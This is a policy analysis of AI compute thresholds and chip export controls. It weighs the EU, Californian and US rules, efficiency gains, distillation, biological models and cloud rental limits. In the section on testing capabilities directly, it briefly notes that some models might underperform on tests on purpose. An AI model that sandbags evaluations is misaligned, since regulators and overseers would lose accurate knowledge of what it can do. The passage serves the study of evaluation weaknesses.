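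Kumar and Manning's forecast assumed that about 90% of training compute would continue to go to models within a factor of ten of the largest. A leading company that trains most of its models well below the largest size would add to the number of models above 10^25 but not to the number above 10^26. The disclosure is therefore a reason to expect the number above 10^26 in 2028 to be in the lower part of the forecast range, although one company's releases cannot refute the forecast.

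Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP and McCandlish's statement can both be true. "Most" allows for a few much larger models, and the largest models may belong to other companies. McCandlish did not identify the exceptions, which could include Anthropic's most capable models. A company that releases several small, cheap models for every large one could truthfully make the same statement even if it used most of its compute on models above the threshold.

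The statement also doesn't specify how far below 10^26 FLOP the models are. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would need only about 11% more compute to come under SB 53, while one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would also fall below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

McCandlish gave a total without saying what it counts, which may be the most important omission. The total could cover pretraining alone, or it could also include reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and synthetic data. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 3.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, pretraining alone would be below California's threshold, but the legal total of 1.05 × 10^26 would be above it.

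## Does a fixed compute threshold still pick out the models that matter?

Negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, when a training run of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier. Three years later, a developer should need less compute to reach the same abilities:

compute needed now = original compute ÷ (annual efficiency gain)^years

The answer depends heavily on which estimate of the efficiency gain is right. The costs assume $3 per GPU-hour:

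| Efficiency gain per year | Compute that matches a 10^25 FLOP run after three years | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.4 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | $780,000 |
| 10 | 10^22 FLOP | $21,000 |

Meanwhile, Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, or 64- to 125-fold over three years. Estimates for individual models fit this rate. Kumar and Manning list Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model of 2023, and the estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is ten times higher.

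A threshold that tracked the frontier would now be around 10^27 FLOP. One that tracked the compute needed to match a 2023 model's abilities would be around 4 × 10^23 FLOP at the middle rate. The EU's threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, which is now too low to single out frontier models and too high to cover all new models that match a 2023 model's abilities.

The EU's compute threshold already excludes some powerful models and includes some ordinary ones. Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold, even though it nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index. Llama 3.1 405B is above it, although DeepSeek-V3 matched that model's performance with about a tenth of the compute.

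### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, so they want thresholds to serve only as a first filter. They argue that the duties a measure triggers should be lighter and more reversible the cruder the measure is. A developer whose model proves harmless in testing should be free to drop its precautions.

Regulators in other fields use thresholds in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

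Heim and Koessler would not base most AI rules on compute. Discrimination by hiring software depends on how an employer uses a model, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

They also expect regulators to update the threshold, and they see reasons to move it either way. Better methods are a reason to lower it. Regulators might raise it if they learn that the models above it are safe, if society gets better at coping with misuse, or if cheaper computing brings too many small developers into scope.

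### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), computer scientist Sara Hooker calls current thresholds shortsighted and expects them to fail. She argues that fixed thresholds suit quantities that hardly change. Hospitals can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care, because birth weights will be much the same in ten years. But the relationship between compute and performance changes every year. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion.

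Hooker also doubts that anyone can say at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. Scaling laws predict loss, often using data from fewer than 100 models. Coding ability has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities have not. She notes that the US did not explain why it chose 10^26, nor did the EU explain why it chose 10^25.

Her leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models only by parameters, while training compute also depends on the amount of data. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training one with 180 billion parameters on 670 billion tokens. Some of the small models that beat large ones may therefore have taken as much compute to train.

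Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. If the only immediate consequence of crossing a threshold is closer scrutiny, a regulator can tolerate some harmless models above it. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, add that regulators don't need to predict when dangerous abilities will appear if they only want to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, the European Commission can designate it individually.

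These replies work better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. A model below the threshold may never get closer scrutiny, and the Commission can designate only models it knows about and has reason to suspect. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they rely partly on other laws to address those risks.

Hooker has also been more accurate about the speed of change. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, citing the arrival of reasoning models as an example of how fast the field was moving.

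The two sides disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Hooker would accept compute as one part of a broader risk index, and both sides want a threshold that changes over time.

### Post-training and reasoning

When the EU drafted its Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to an essay that Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Developers have since learned to get large improvements from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The essay gives two examples:

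| Change | Extra training compute, relative to pretraining | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-high | Probably under 10% | GPQA Diamond (science) | 48% | 77% |
| GPT-4o to o1-high | Probably under 10% | MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, start to end of reinforcement learning | About 20% | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 10% | 71% |

The OpenAI figures are less certain, because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o. Training also does not account for all of the improvement, since o1-high spends longer on each answer. DeepSeek's result is easier to interpret because it tracks one model through one training run. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, and reinforcement learning raised total training compute from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The model became far better at mathematics while staying well below every threshold that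 applies to advanced models.

A law can count the compute used to train a model to reason, as the EU and California do. But adding up the operations gives each one equal weight, even though an operation spent on reasoning training can improve a model's abilities much more than one spent on further pretraining.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most 14% among large models, and because developers fine-tune so often that recounting each time would be a burden. Recounting would still be a burden, but training after pretraining no longer adds so little compute. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace cannot last, because a stage that starts at 10% of pretraining compute would match pretraining within five months and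 then be limited by the total supply of chips. But it could last long enough to make a pretraining-only count seriously misleading.

Another option is to set the threshold lower to allow for improvements made after pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that these enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than today's models would justify. However, this also brings more developers under the rules from the start.

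### Computation at use time

A developer or user can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computation each time. The simplest way is to let it try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The user still has to recognise the right answer, so use-time computation helps most when answers are easy to check. A program can check whether software runs, for instance, but it cannot easily check whether a business plan is good.

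Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI's essay shows that OpenAI's o3 did much better on a test when it could use tools, with no change in training compute. Hooker makes the same point about document lookup, which can supply recent or specialised knowledge that the model never learned.

Ansari illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can sample many answers or reason for longer. The estimate by Davidson and colleagues, which Hooker also cites, supports a smaller saving, by a factor of 5 to 20. Even a tenfold saving would lower the training compute needed from California's threshold to the EU's.

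Erben and colleagues exclude use-time computation from the count because it mostly happens after the developer releases the model. That makes sense for a number reported before release, since the developer cannot know how long customers will run the model. A later safety test can make up for the omission if the testers give the model tools and ample computation for each task, but a model below the threshold may never get such a test.

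### Distillation

Distillation uses compute in three places: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce examples, and training the student on them. A rule that counts only the student's training can greatly understate the compute behind a capable model. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, while training the teacher took more than 4 × 10^24, over 5,000 times as much. The student's figure also excludes its original pretraining, which another company had already done.

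Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would cause the opposite problem, making weak distilled models look as powerful as strong ones. DeepSeek's distilled models scored between 28.9% and 72.6% on competition mathematics, depending on their size, yet R1's compute would be added to the total for each of them. Neither the student's compute alone nor the combined total is a good measure of a distilled model's capability.

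Lawmakers have not settled on how to count compute for distilled models. The Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out the training of a teacher model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, however, the guidelines count the original model's compute when a developer distils or compresses a larger model into a smaller one. New York's legislature originally covered some distilled models explicitly. It removed that clause in March, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

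Synthetic data raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text that GPT-4o generated, and Epoch AI estimates that producing this text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. A developer may also generate 100 answers to a question and keep only the best, so two developers with identical datasets could report very different compute totals.

### Biological sequence models

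Specialised models, such as those trained on proteins, are the hardest case for a single compute threshold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters, so a developer can train a model on proteins much as Google trained BERT on text. The model learns patterns that recur in real proteins by predicting hidden letters. A biologist can then use it to predict a protein's properties or design a new one.

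The same knowledge could help someone design a pathogen, which is why President Biden's 2023 executive order set its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for these models. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about one-hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models.

By July 2024, only one model, the protein model xTrimoPGLM, appeared to have passed the biological threshold. Hooker, citing an analysis by Maug and colleagues, puts its training compute at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the threshold. Such a run would cost about $1.3 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Many other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Hooker sees no sign that they were clearly more dangerous than earlier models, but she cites no safety tests that would settle the question.

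It was also easy to build a model with biological abilities that the lower limit did not cover, because that limit applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model trained on scientific material, can work with biological sequences, but they did not make up most of its training data. Hooker reads "primarily" as more than half. On that reading, a developer could raise the limit from 10^23 to 10^26 operations by mixing in slightly more ordinary text than biological data, which would roughly double the size of the run.

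Lowering the threshold for biological models would extend it to researchers with very small budgets. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about a year on a university machine with eight H100s, and a run of 10^22 takes about five weeks. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological models at all. Few studies have measured how these models improve with scale, and data quality seems to matter more for them than for general models.

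That order is no longer in force, and none of the state or EU thresholds is specific to biology. A model that produces only protein sequences would probably not count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, because their criteria include the ability to generate text, speech, images or video.

### Two aims that pull apart

Whether these weaknesses are serious depends on what the threshold is for. It might be meant to identify the most capable models of the day, so that a regulator can learn what is new about them, or to identify every model above a fixed level of danger, regardless of who makes it or when. In 2023 one number could serve both aims, because only the largest training runs produced the most capable models.

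Cheaper training does little to stop a fixed compute threshold from catching the most capable models. As frontier training runs grow, they stay above the threshold, and more and more ordinary models cross it too. This wastes effort for the regulator and the developers of those models, but the regulator can fix it by raising the threshold.

If the aim is to catch every dangerous model, the errors are worse and harder to correct. Suppose that a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 was just dangerous enough to need oversight. If efficiency triples each year, developers can now build an equally capable model for $780,000, and the cost will keep falling. To keep catching such models, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That would also cover older models that used as much compute but worse methods, so the law might need a different threshold for each year of training. Erben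 and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because they expect that doing so would capture too many old models.

The danger posed by a given capability also changes over time. Heim and Koessler point out that a model able to find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix them. The threshold would therefore need to fall at most as fast as training efficiency improves. In fields where defence is slow, such as protection against new diseases, it might need to fall almost that fast.

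A threshold aimed at the frontier can still give early warning about models below it. If a frontier model shows a dangerous ability, the regulator can expect open-weight developers to reach a similar level some months later. This works only if the largest training runs still produce the most capable models, which is likely according to Epoch AI's essay.

Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) is less confident. He argues that regulators have relied on having only a few known companies to watch. If pretraining stops being decisive, he says, more companies will be able to build leading models, using more varied methods. Caputo wrote when many researchers thought pretraining was reaching its limits, and frontier runs have kept growing since. But his worry about which models to watch has some support, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the American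 thresholds, according to Sam McCandlish.

### What to count

Any compute threshold also needs an accounting standard, and the main proposals disagree about several kinds of work.

Casper and colleagues would count almost everything a project uses toward its compute total, except free resources from other developers. A company could exploit that exemption by openly releasing a half-trained model and then counting only the remaining training. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues would also count anything the same developer had released in roughly the previous six months. Developers would have to submit itemised reports that an auditor could check, with reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.

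The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers a narrower count that excludes discarded branches and repeated calculations. Heim and Koessler recommend its guidance and argue that the details are not critical while training compute grows about fourfold a year. Erben and colleagues propose counting only computation that directly changes the released model's parameters. This rule is fairly simple but leaves out most synthetic data generation, which the preamble to the AI Act explicitly counts.

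Researchers also disagree about whether to exempt safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training, because training that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. If regulators allow the exemption, they will need the itemised reports to judge each claim.

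A compute threshold also needs a rule for counting the compute of combined models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Its training compute could be counted as the sum, 10^26 FLOP, or as the compute of the largest component, 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues prefer the lower figure because combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if that happened.

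Measuring total training compute is easier than defining it. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes two ways to measure it, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware. The results usually agree within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting.

They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check would find some dishonest developers, but it would also flag developers who had distilled a stronger model or found a better method.

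A twofold error in measuring training compute is small compared with how much the capability attainable at a fixed threshold changes over time. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given result halves in less than eight months.

### Raising or lowering the number

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they thought the current one would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also proposed reviewing it twice a year. Frontier compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold would have to double about every six months to keep pace with the largest runs.

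Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt developers whose runs cost between about $21 million and $210 million from the duties for systemic risk. Lowering it to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would extend those duties to developers spending $780,000 on training, for whom a risk assessment and security measures could cost as much as the training.

Developers can avoid any fixed threshold by using slightly less compute or by timing a training run around a review. Erben and colleagues propose publishing the likely range of future thresholds so that developers can plan, though this would also help those who want to stay below the threshold.

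*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds encourage large companies to use less compute, as start-ups, universities and Chinese companies already must because they are short of chips. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. This is a good reply to the charge that thresholds are easy to evade, but it does not help a regulator that wants to catch every dangerous model, because better methods lower the compute needed to train one whether or not anyone is trying to avoid the rules.

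### A line that follows the frontier

A threshold could instead move automatically. Kumar and Manning's forecast includes one that stays at a tenth of the largest training run and covers a fairly steady number of models each year. Such a rule would suit small developers, who would stay out of scope as long as they used far less compute than the leaders. The AI Act's approach is already partly relative, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but its compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

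The drawback is that one company's decision can change other companies' duties. If the largest run is Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the line is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 is just above it. If someone completes a run above 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the line rises above GPT-5, although GPT-5 is no safer than before. A leading developer could influence the line by choosing when to disclose a large run. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend in frontier compute, which one disclosure would affect much less.

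Hooker proposes ranking each year's models on an index of several risk measures and examining the top 5% to 10%. The index would reduce the reliance on compute, and regulators would always have some current models to study. But the number of models examined would grow with the number ranked. The top 5% of 300 models is 15. If cheaper training adds another 300 small models, the top 5% becomes 30, and the additional 15 come from further down the list. A rule meant for leading developers would gradually extend to medium-sized ones unless regulators excluded very small models from the ranking.

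### Testing capabilities directly

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked in 2024 whether regulation should be based on a system's risks instead of its cost and compute. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. In principle, such a definition is the best way to catch every dangerous model, since it would treat a cheap distilled model and an expensive original alike if they could do the same things.

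Heim and Koessler prefer to use a compute threshold first to select which models to test, because testing has several weaknesses. A regulator can test a model only after much of the training is over, and small changes in wording can alter the results. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because another tester might find a better way to bring it out. A developer could also choose favorable tests or train a model to do badly on them, and some models might underperform on purpose.

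Checking compute before test results matters most to small developers. If the law depended on test results alone, every developer might have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to it. With a threshold, a university group can multiply two numbers and know that it is exempt. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. As a compromise, the regulator could pay for inexpensive tests of prominent models below the threshold and examine more closely those that do unusually well.

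Companies sometimes use effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the efficiency gain since some earlier date. In theory it corrects for the drift that efficiency gains cause in a fixed threshold, but regulators would first have to agree on how fast efficiency improves. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 in 2023 terms if efficiency has tripled each year, or 10^27 if it has grown tenfold each year. A threshold of 10^26 would cover the model at the second rate but not at the first. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

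### Size and spending

California's revenue test and the spending test in Anthropic's proposal assess the developer as well as the model. They give small companies the most dependable protection, because efficiency gains alone don't push a company above the threshold. They also place the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them.

However, a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A ten-person firm that distils a powerful model has the same small revenue as one that makes a harmless chatbot. A revenue test can also exempt a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing, which is a reason to count spending too. Companies could try to avoid the test by splitting their work among several legal entities, but California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, and Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners on a project as one developer.

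A test based on training cost has other weaknesses. Erben and colleagues note that regulators would have to adjust it for falling chip prices as well as better methods, and decide whether to include salaries and experiments. Developers can also shift spending between categories. For example, they can replace data written by people, which is expensive but takes no training compute, with cheap data written by a model, which takes a lot.

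For this reason, Casper and colleagues want separate cost and compute thresholds, and would regulate any project that exceeds either one. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, required a new model to exceed both, so a developer could have avoided the rules by staying under one. Requiring only one closes this gap, but it would also cover a small developer whose run passed the compute threshold, however little it had spent.

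## Do controls on chips and cloud computing still limit who can train?

Access controls limit how many advanced chips a developer can buy or rent, so they become somewhat less effective when a given model takes fewer chips to train. How much less depends on the government's goal, which may be to slow a rival country's leading developers, keep a dangerous capability away from small groups, or verify an international limit on training. Controls on large clusters should stay effective longest against a rival's leading developers, because frontier training runs keep growing. They are least effective against small groups, which need fewer chips every year to get the same result.

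### The rules in December 2026

The United States has the most extensive access controls:

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for exporting advanced chips to China | In force since 2022, eased for some chips in January 2026 |
| Licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
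| Identity checks on all foreign customers of US cloud companies | Part of Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 |
| Location checks on exported chips | In a bill before Congress |
| International monitoring of large data centres | Proposals only |

The US government presumes that it will refuse licences to export most advanced chips to China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Under the new policy, shipments of an eligible chip to China may not exceed half of its US sales, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places.

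China then added import licences of its own. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August China approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under these licences. The US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. At about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just over five weeks in a single cluster at 40% utilisation.

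Until November, the controls applied mainly to owning chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 US government opinion that providing cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. It still needed a licence to own them there, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May.

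The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now restricts large rentals too. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.

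The same rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although US-based companies can still send chips to their own sites there. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Framework.

### Customer checks and chip tracking

The November rule makes exporters and data centres find out who owns their customers. It has no general requirement that they verify customers' identities or ask what customers are training. A company with no links to an embargoed country can rent as much computing power as it can afford.

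Cloud companies could check much more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by readiness. Billing records, which already show chip types and hours, are usable today. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but only with customers who were not trying to disguise their work. It also detects only that a customer is training a model, which many legitimate customers do.

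Checking where chips are after export would help enforce the licences. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a leading proposal against smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would require a security mechanism for exported chips within a year of becoming law. The mechanism could be a location signal from the chip, an inspection or a statement from the company. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill.

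The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that smugglers could move chips before inspectors arrive, because the committee's text allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports the point.

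### How much can a company train below the cloud limit?

The November rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a total of about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s, at one data centre or across linked ones, would reach the limit.

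At 40% utilisation, that many chips can do about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day:

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, main phase | 1.1 × 10^24 | 42 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 7 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 53 years |

The limit prevents a frontier run but still allows a company to repeat DeepSeek-V3 if it is willing to wait. As training methods improve, developers will gradually be able to train more capable models within the limit. If efficiency triples each year, a developer will be able to match GPT-5 about three years after its release with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes three months at the limit. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, matching GPT-5 will take less than a month only two years after its release. The government could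 lower the limit, but the rule would then cover more data centres and more ordinary customers.

Developers can also get chips without renting them. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a brief second-hand summary. About 1.5 million H100s would draw that much power. Even if the true figure is a tenth as large, smuggled chips could support much bigger training runs than the cloud limit allows.

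### DeepSeek and the case for export controls

DeepSeek is the standard example for both sides of the argument about export controls. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the GPU-hours, on slower H800 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) argues that this shows controls cannot completely prevent a targeted country from building models close to the frontier. On this reading, a shortage of chips pushes developers to find better methods, and the controls achieve little.

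The other reading of DeepSeek's case is that the controls hurt the company. Its chief executive said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were its problem, and that money never had been. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rules and legal to export until the US government restricted it in October 2023. The comparison with Llama also favors DeepSeek, because Llama used an unusually large amount of compute.

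DeepSeek's case refutes the claim that limiting chips keeps a skilled company far from the frontier. It doesn't show how well strict controls would work, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have trained with unlimited chips, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. The weaker claim that a shortage of chips causes delay is consistent with the lag of roughly six to eight months between the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and the leading closed ones. But other things, such as less experience or less money, could also cause the lag.

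### Which advances need large clusters?

Sanderson and colleagues studied how far developers could progress if their supply of chips stopped growing. They divided better training methods into two groups. Compute-independent advances save a similar proportion of compute at every scale. Compute-dependent advances, like the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, help little or even do harm in small runs and bring substantial benefits only in large ones.

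They estimated from published results that the transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 times, and mixture-of-experts models a gain of 7 to 11 times. They classed both as compute-dependent. Each compute-independent method they examined gave a gain of less than two times.

The researchers then trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time to a baseline. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They measured each method's gain as the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the changed model took to reach that loss. If the changed model never reached it, they compared the steps both models needed to reach the changed model's best loss.

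| Method | What it does | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the distance between tokens | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less waiting for memory | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
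| All three together | | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares part of the attention calculation to save memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Lets each token look at only some earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention gains almost nothing here because the measure counts training steps. It did cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

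The experiments support the study's argument only in part. The two compute-dependent methods improved with scale, as predicted, but never beat the baseline, so the evidence that such methods help in large runs comes from the published comparisons. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, although gains of this kind should stay about the same. Both models were tiny, and the researchers stopped training long before the models had learned all they could, so 3.5 is not a reliable estimate for a frontier run.

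Even a reliable 3.5-fold gain would not make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. The gain also comes from published methods that every developer can use, so it improves both the rival's and the leader's performance. A gain narrows the gap in compute only if the rival finds it first or needs it more.

Large clusters matter most for discovering methods that help only at scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study, suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Josephson expects export controls to slow progress by making these advances harder to find and test. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that methods have kept improving even though few developers carry out the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading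 company may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

But once someone publishes such a method, any rival with enough chips can use it. Google researchers developed much of the mixture-of-experts approach that DeepSeek later adopted. Export controls therefore delay a rival most when the leaders also keep their methods private.

### How much delay does a shortage buy?

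Suppose controls hold a rival to a tenth of the leader's training compute, and both sides' methods improve at the same rate. The formula for the delay between two budgets also applies to chips. If the rival's chip supply stays fixed, it matches one of the leader's models after 2.1 years when efficiency triples each year, and after one year when efficiency grows tenfold each year. Faster progress in methods therefore reduces how much a given chip shortage benefits the country that imposes it. Distillation shortens the delay further, since the rival can learn from the leader's model after its release.

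But as long as the largest runs produce the best models and need four to five times as much compute each year, a rival with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind in compute. A chip shortage also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, neither of which is reflected in the cost of a single training run. Export controls can therefore still slow improvements in a rival's best models long after they have stopped preventing it from matching older ones.

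The controls also have costs for the country that imposes them. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that customers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business in the first weeks after the November rule. Some of this business may return once data centres get licences.

### Keeping a capability from small groups

Small groups are much harder to stop. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer with 100 H100s can now take about three and a half months to train a model that matches one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. A group in the United States needs no export licence, and its order for 100 H100s would look like the orders of many start-ups.

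Customer checks could still find people the authorities already suspect. But to find unknown groups, providers would have to examine many ordinary customers, and a group that owned its chips would not need a provider. Checks on individual chips are useful whatever the size of the cluster, but a group that needs only a hundred chips can get them even if very few escape the controls, or use older chips that have no tracking mechanism.

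Specialised biological models are even harder to control this way. The 2023 executive order set its threshold for such models at 10^23 FLOP, and a limit on chips low enough to prevent a training run of that size would cover a single university server.

### What would an international limit require?

Under an international limit, each country must be confident that the others are obeying it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for agreements on AI and their enforcement. Four would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. Aaron Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement sets the lowest limit, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one ten times as high. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set the highest limits.

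| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Chip cost of a run at the limit | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | $2.1 million | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | $21 million | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | $2.1 billion | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | $2.1 billion | 10^25 FLOP |

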